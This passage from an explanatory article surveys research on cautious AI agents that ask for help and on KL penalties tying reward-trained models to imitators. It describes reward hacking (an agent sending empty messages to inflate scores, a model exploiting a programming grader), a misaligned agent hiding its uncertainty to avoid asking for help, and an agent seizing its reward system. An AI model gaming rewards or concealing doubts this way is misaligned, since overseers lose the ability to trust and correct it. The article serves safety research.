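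If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per step approaches zero. A cautious agent can't achieve this if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose a run has T steps and each situation lies at a distance of T. The policy might earn 1 point every time, or it might lose about T points the first time the agent tries it. The agent could therefore miss T points by never trying the policy, or lose about T by trying it once.

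This guarantee is weaker than the one Christiano wanted for catastrophes. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, a long enough run can make up for any single loss. The agent also learns about danger by causing some harm. Plaut would like agents to also learn from close calls, such as one car passing within inches of another. But a near miss and a crash are almost the same situation with very different results, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that small changes in a situation change the outcome only slightly.

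The model also assumes that a safe default always exists. For a chatbot asked about medicine, declining to answer is often close to one. For the table-clearing robot, it might be to put down whatever it is holding and stop, unless it is holding a hot pan near the toddler. But a car in the fast lane can't safely stop, and an agent that quits halfway through moving a family's savings between banks might leave the money in neither account. In such cases, the developers have to design a fallback in advance, such as pulling over, and it has to work in the unfamiliar situations where the agent needs it.

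### Agents that would rather not ask

All of this assumes that the agent reports its doubts honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He wants requests for help to be part of the agent's training, rather than a way to catch a misaligned agent after its release. Training it this way would keep it uncertain about its true objective and give it a reason to ask, because the answer would help it achieve whatever that objective turns out to be.

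An agent has that reason only while it is uncertain, and the CoinRun agent gave no sign of uncertainty about whether to pursue the coin or the wall. Cohen and colleagues' imitator is less exposed to this problem, because a fixed formula determines its chance of asking and it has no reward to lose by asking. A neural network that learns from rewards when to ask might stop asking when it should outside its training distribution, as with any other learned behaviour.

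## A reward-trained model tied to an imitator

The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed can only copy a person, and developers usually want more than that. They often take a model trained to imitate people and train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty becomes unreliable in new situations. A good imitator is uncertain what the person would do there, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can take those actions without a large penalty.

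On this view, the danger comes from the reward training. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction and explain why they think these arguments are mistaken.

### How the penalty works

Developers often use a learned reward in reinforcement learning, and an agent that pursues only this reward may exploit its errors. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers therefore typically train it to maximize

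expected reward − β · KL(agent ‖ reference)

The reference is often the model as it was before the reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all x of P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

If the agent always does something that the reference would do with probability q, the divergence is log(1/q), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. That is 4.6 nats for a probability of one in 100 and 10 nats for one in 22,026. If the reference would never do it, the divergence is infinite, so no reward could outweigh it.

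Other measures of distance lack this last property. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. If this distance were limited to 0.01, the table-clearing robot could still throw out the pills about 1% of the time, even if its reference were a perfect copy of a friend who would never do that.

But the KL penalty only discourages actions that are merely rare. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the solution to the training objective:

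agent's probability of x ∝ reference's probability of x · exp(reward for x / β)

Suppose the reference produces a bad output one time in 1,000, and the reward overrates that output by 10β. The odds of that output rise by a factor of e¹⁰, so the agent produces it about 96% of the time, even though the agent's divergence from the reference is only 6.4 nats.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used such a penalty, but practice has since varied more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects omit it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically resets the reference model, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training. After a reset, the penalty no longer limits how far the agent moves from the original imitator.

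### Close to the copy but far from the person

Even a tiny divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose the trusted person never produces heads, the imitator produces heads 0.5% of the time, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitator. Then:

- KL(agent ‖ imitator) = 0
- KL(person ‖ imitator) = log(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005
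- KL(agent ‖ person) = ∞

The third is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the person never does. If heads means throwing out the pills, the robot is very close to its imitator but still does something the friend would rule out.

Training on recordings makes only the second quantity small. It penalizes an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to what the person did, but only slightly for giving a small probability to things the person never does. Reward training can then increase that small probability. With a budget of 5.3 nats for this decision, the robot could throw out the pills every time.

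### Why an unfamiliar situation gives the agent room

The paper's main theorem is about an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. Its candidate models of the person are all possible computer programs, and a program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ. The imitator then updates these weights much as the cautious imitator does. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists use it as a model of ideal prediction.

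Suppose the friend leaves the pills alone at thousands of recorded dinners, and then the power fails for the first time. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the friend's actions. Write a second version that does the same until the first power cut, and from then on follows a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second version is longer by at most Δ bits, which is enough to describe a power cut, the reward and a search for a good plan. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
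3. Until the power fails, the two versions make identical predictions. No recording can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. Every program has a second version like this. When the power fails, the second versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking plan at least 2^(−Δ) of the probability it would have if the imitator were certain of it. An agent that adopts the plan has a divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

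In symbols, if E is the new event and U is the reward, then

KL(agent ‖ imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The third term describes how good a plan the search should look for, where v is the target value and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the search code and doesn't depend on the event or the length of the history.

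The agent incurs this divergence from the imitator only once. After it has taken a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator starts to predict more of them, so continuing adds little divergence. If Δ were 20 bits, the total would be at most 13.9 nats, whether the agent followed the plan for 100 steps or a million. The agent could also imitate the friend closely until the power failed and use all of its allowed divergence afterwards.

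Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that policies which nearly maximize it are unacceptably risky. For example, a very capable agent might take control of the system that delivers its rewards. The theorem doesn't establish that the plan is harmful, but if the assumption holds, the friend's good intentions don't help, because the bound is the same however safely the friend behaves.

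The bound matters mainly for agents with large total budgets. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, and a program that searches for good plans would be far longer. But a limit that looks strict for each token (a word or part of a word) can allow a large total over a long task. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and diverges from its reference by an average of 0.05 nats on each has a total budget of 5,000 nats, equivalent to about 900 characters of code.

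### Why more recordings help so slowly

More recordings make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the number of recordings doesn't appear in the bound. They help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Once the recordings include a power cut, for example, the agent has to wait for a different new event, which may take more bits to describe.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this improvement is very slow. Over time, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. The proof uses events of the form "step number T has arrived". Some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, so however much time has passed, some simple event has still not happened.

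That first may be too far in the future to matter, since the proposition doesn't limit how long the agent would have to wait. The practical case depends more on experience, such as self-driving cars continuing to encounter road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

### The teacher that stopped talking

To look for the same pattern in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of the openly available language model Mixtral, which only predicts text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. Each chat ended after 256 tokens.

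The reference for the agent was also Mixtral. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but a weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a stronger one kept it from learning at all. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole chat, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The 20-nat agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the scoring model gave each one a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agent could raise its total score by fitting more of them into a chat. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and scored 0.9, a chat would have room for six and earn 5.4 points. If an empty exchange took 8 tokens, it would have room for 32 and earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns.

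The agent used most of its budget in the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so further silence used almost none of the budget. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agent used nearly all of it to move toward the same behavior.

The language model GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

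| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the chat without raising the total budget halved the average budget per token, but it didn't make the agents behave more like the base model. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence over a task rather than the divergence per token.

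The 10-nat budget also gives a rough measure of how far the agent had moved from human behaviour. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, an agent with this budget can reliably do something that Mixtral would do only once in 22,000 chats. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral had learned to imitate. But they didn't measure this, and empty turns may be more common in web text than in real conversations because web text probably includes blank worksheets and broken transcripts.

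The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to push an imitator into a simple, unhumanlike pattern, but it doesn't show that high-reward plans are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. It also involved no unprecedented event, and the harm was mild.

### Other evidence on the penalty

Later experiments also found the penalty hard to set. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a Llama model on scores from a small judge and checked the results with a stronger one. They found similar reward hacking with no penalty and with four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

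A strong enough penalty can stop reward hacking, but it may also stop useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit the grader in programming tasks and did so 49.8% of the time under one prompt. Increasing the penalty suppressed the exploits, but the model's accuracy then stayed within three percentage points of its level before training.

These tests show that the penalty can fail on ordinary tasks, which is different from failing in new situations. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that the penalty's success also depends on how rare very large errors in the reward are. If they are rare enough, a penalty of suitable strength can still lead to good results. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are not so rare, an agent can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful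 than the base model. The reward models they measured were consistent with the safer case, though they warn that future rewards may not be.

### Replacing "wouldn't" with "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference. The usual rule is "don't do anything I wouldn't do", but an ordinary imitator can enforce it only for actions that it predicts with confidence the person would never take. They would replace this with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which also penalizes actions the person might never take.

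The reference model is the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns. Suppose three equally weighted models of the friend put the probability of throwing out the pills at 0, 0.01 and 0.05. An ordinary imitator averages these to 0.02, so the robot can throw the pills out every time if it is allowed to diverge from the imitator by 3.9 nats. The cautious imitator uses 0, so no finite limit on divergence lets the robot throw them out.

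The proof takes one line. As long as the true model of the person is among the leading models, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Lowering the probabilities in the reference can only raise the divergence, so

KL(agent ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ person)

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, including in situations that neither has met before. If the person would never take some action, the agent won't either, however much reward that action would earn.

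The drawback of this guarantee is that the agent sometimes declines to act. If the leading models disagree so much that their lowest probabilities for each action add up to only 0.2, an agent that always acts uses at least log(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats, on that decision. With a limit of 10 nats, it could make only six such decisions. It can avoid using them up by asking the person for help instead.

### What stands in the way

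Nobody has a practical version of this reference, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the leading models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the group covers every relevant possibility. The CoinRun experiments support their caution, because disagreement among networks was a poor signal of when to ask.

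*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can run today. It draws an answer from one of several models and tends to reject it if the other models assign it a much lower probability. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which models those are. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned any of these pictures, and it declined 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and none with R = 4.

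This method works poorly for long texts. Two good language models may express the same answer in different words, and each gives the other's exact wording a tiny probability, so the method would nearly always decline to answer. It also assumes enough of the models are safe, and it combines already trained models without training an agent to seek reward.

Other researchers have tried to make the reward more cautious or more accurate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents with a deliberately pessimistic reward did better without a KL penalty than with one. Dandapanthula and colleagues had experts label outputs that reward training was likely to favour, then used the labels to correct the reward before training on it. This reduced reward hacking in tests on clinical notes, but labelling the base model's ordinary outputs did not.

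It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to real imitators. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but argue that if ideal reasoning causes problems, developers should be wary as their systems approach it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that language models already approximate Solomonoff induction.

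Some neural imitators have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots and found that imitators became more confident away from the demonstrations, even though their predictions there were poor. If the agent and the imitator have the same spread σ in their actions, the divergence between them is

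(difference between their average actions)² / (2σ²)

For a difference of 1, this is 0.5 nats if σ is 1 and 50 nats if σ is 0.1. An overconfident imitator therefore keeps the agent close to the imitator's bad guesses, which makes the agent less capable but also limits its ability to pursue a bad goal. Rudner and colleagues improved performance by using a reference that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations. If Cohen and colleagues are right, that uncertainty also gives a reward-seeking agent more freedom in new situations.

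Cohen and colleagues expect that even a perfect version of the cautious reference would allow performance only somewhat above human level, not the best possible. In a forum discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if people can judge rewards in a new situation, they can probably also judge what normal behaviour would be there. The first commenter thought people can judge rewards in more situations than they can judge behaviour, since a person can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. An agent tied to the cautious imitator would probably have to ask for help at those steps, and the person might not know the answer.
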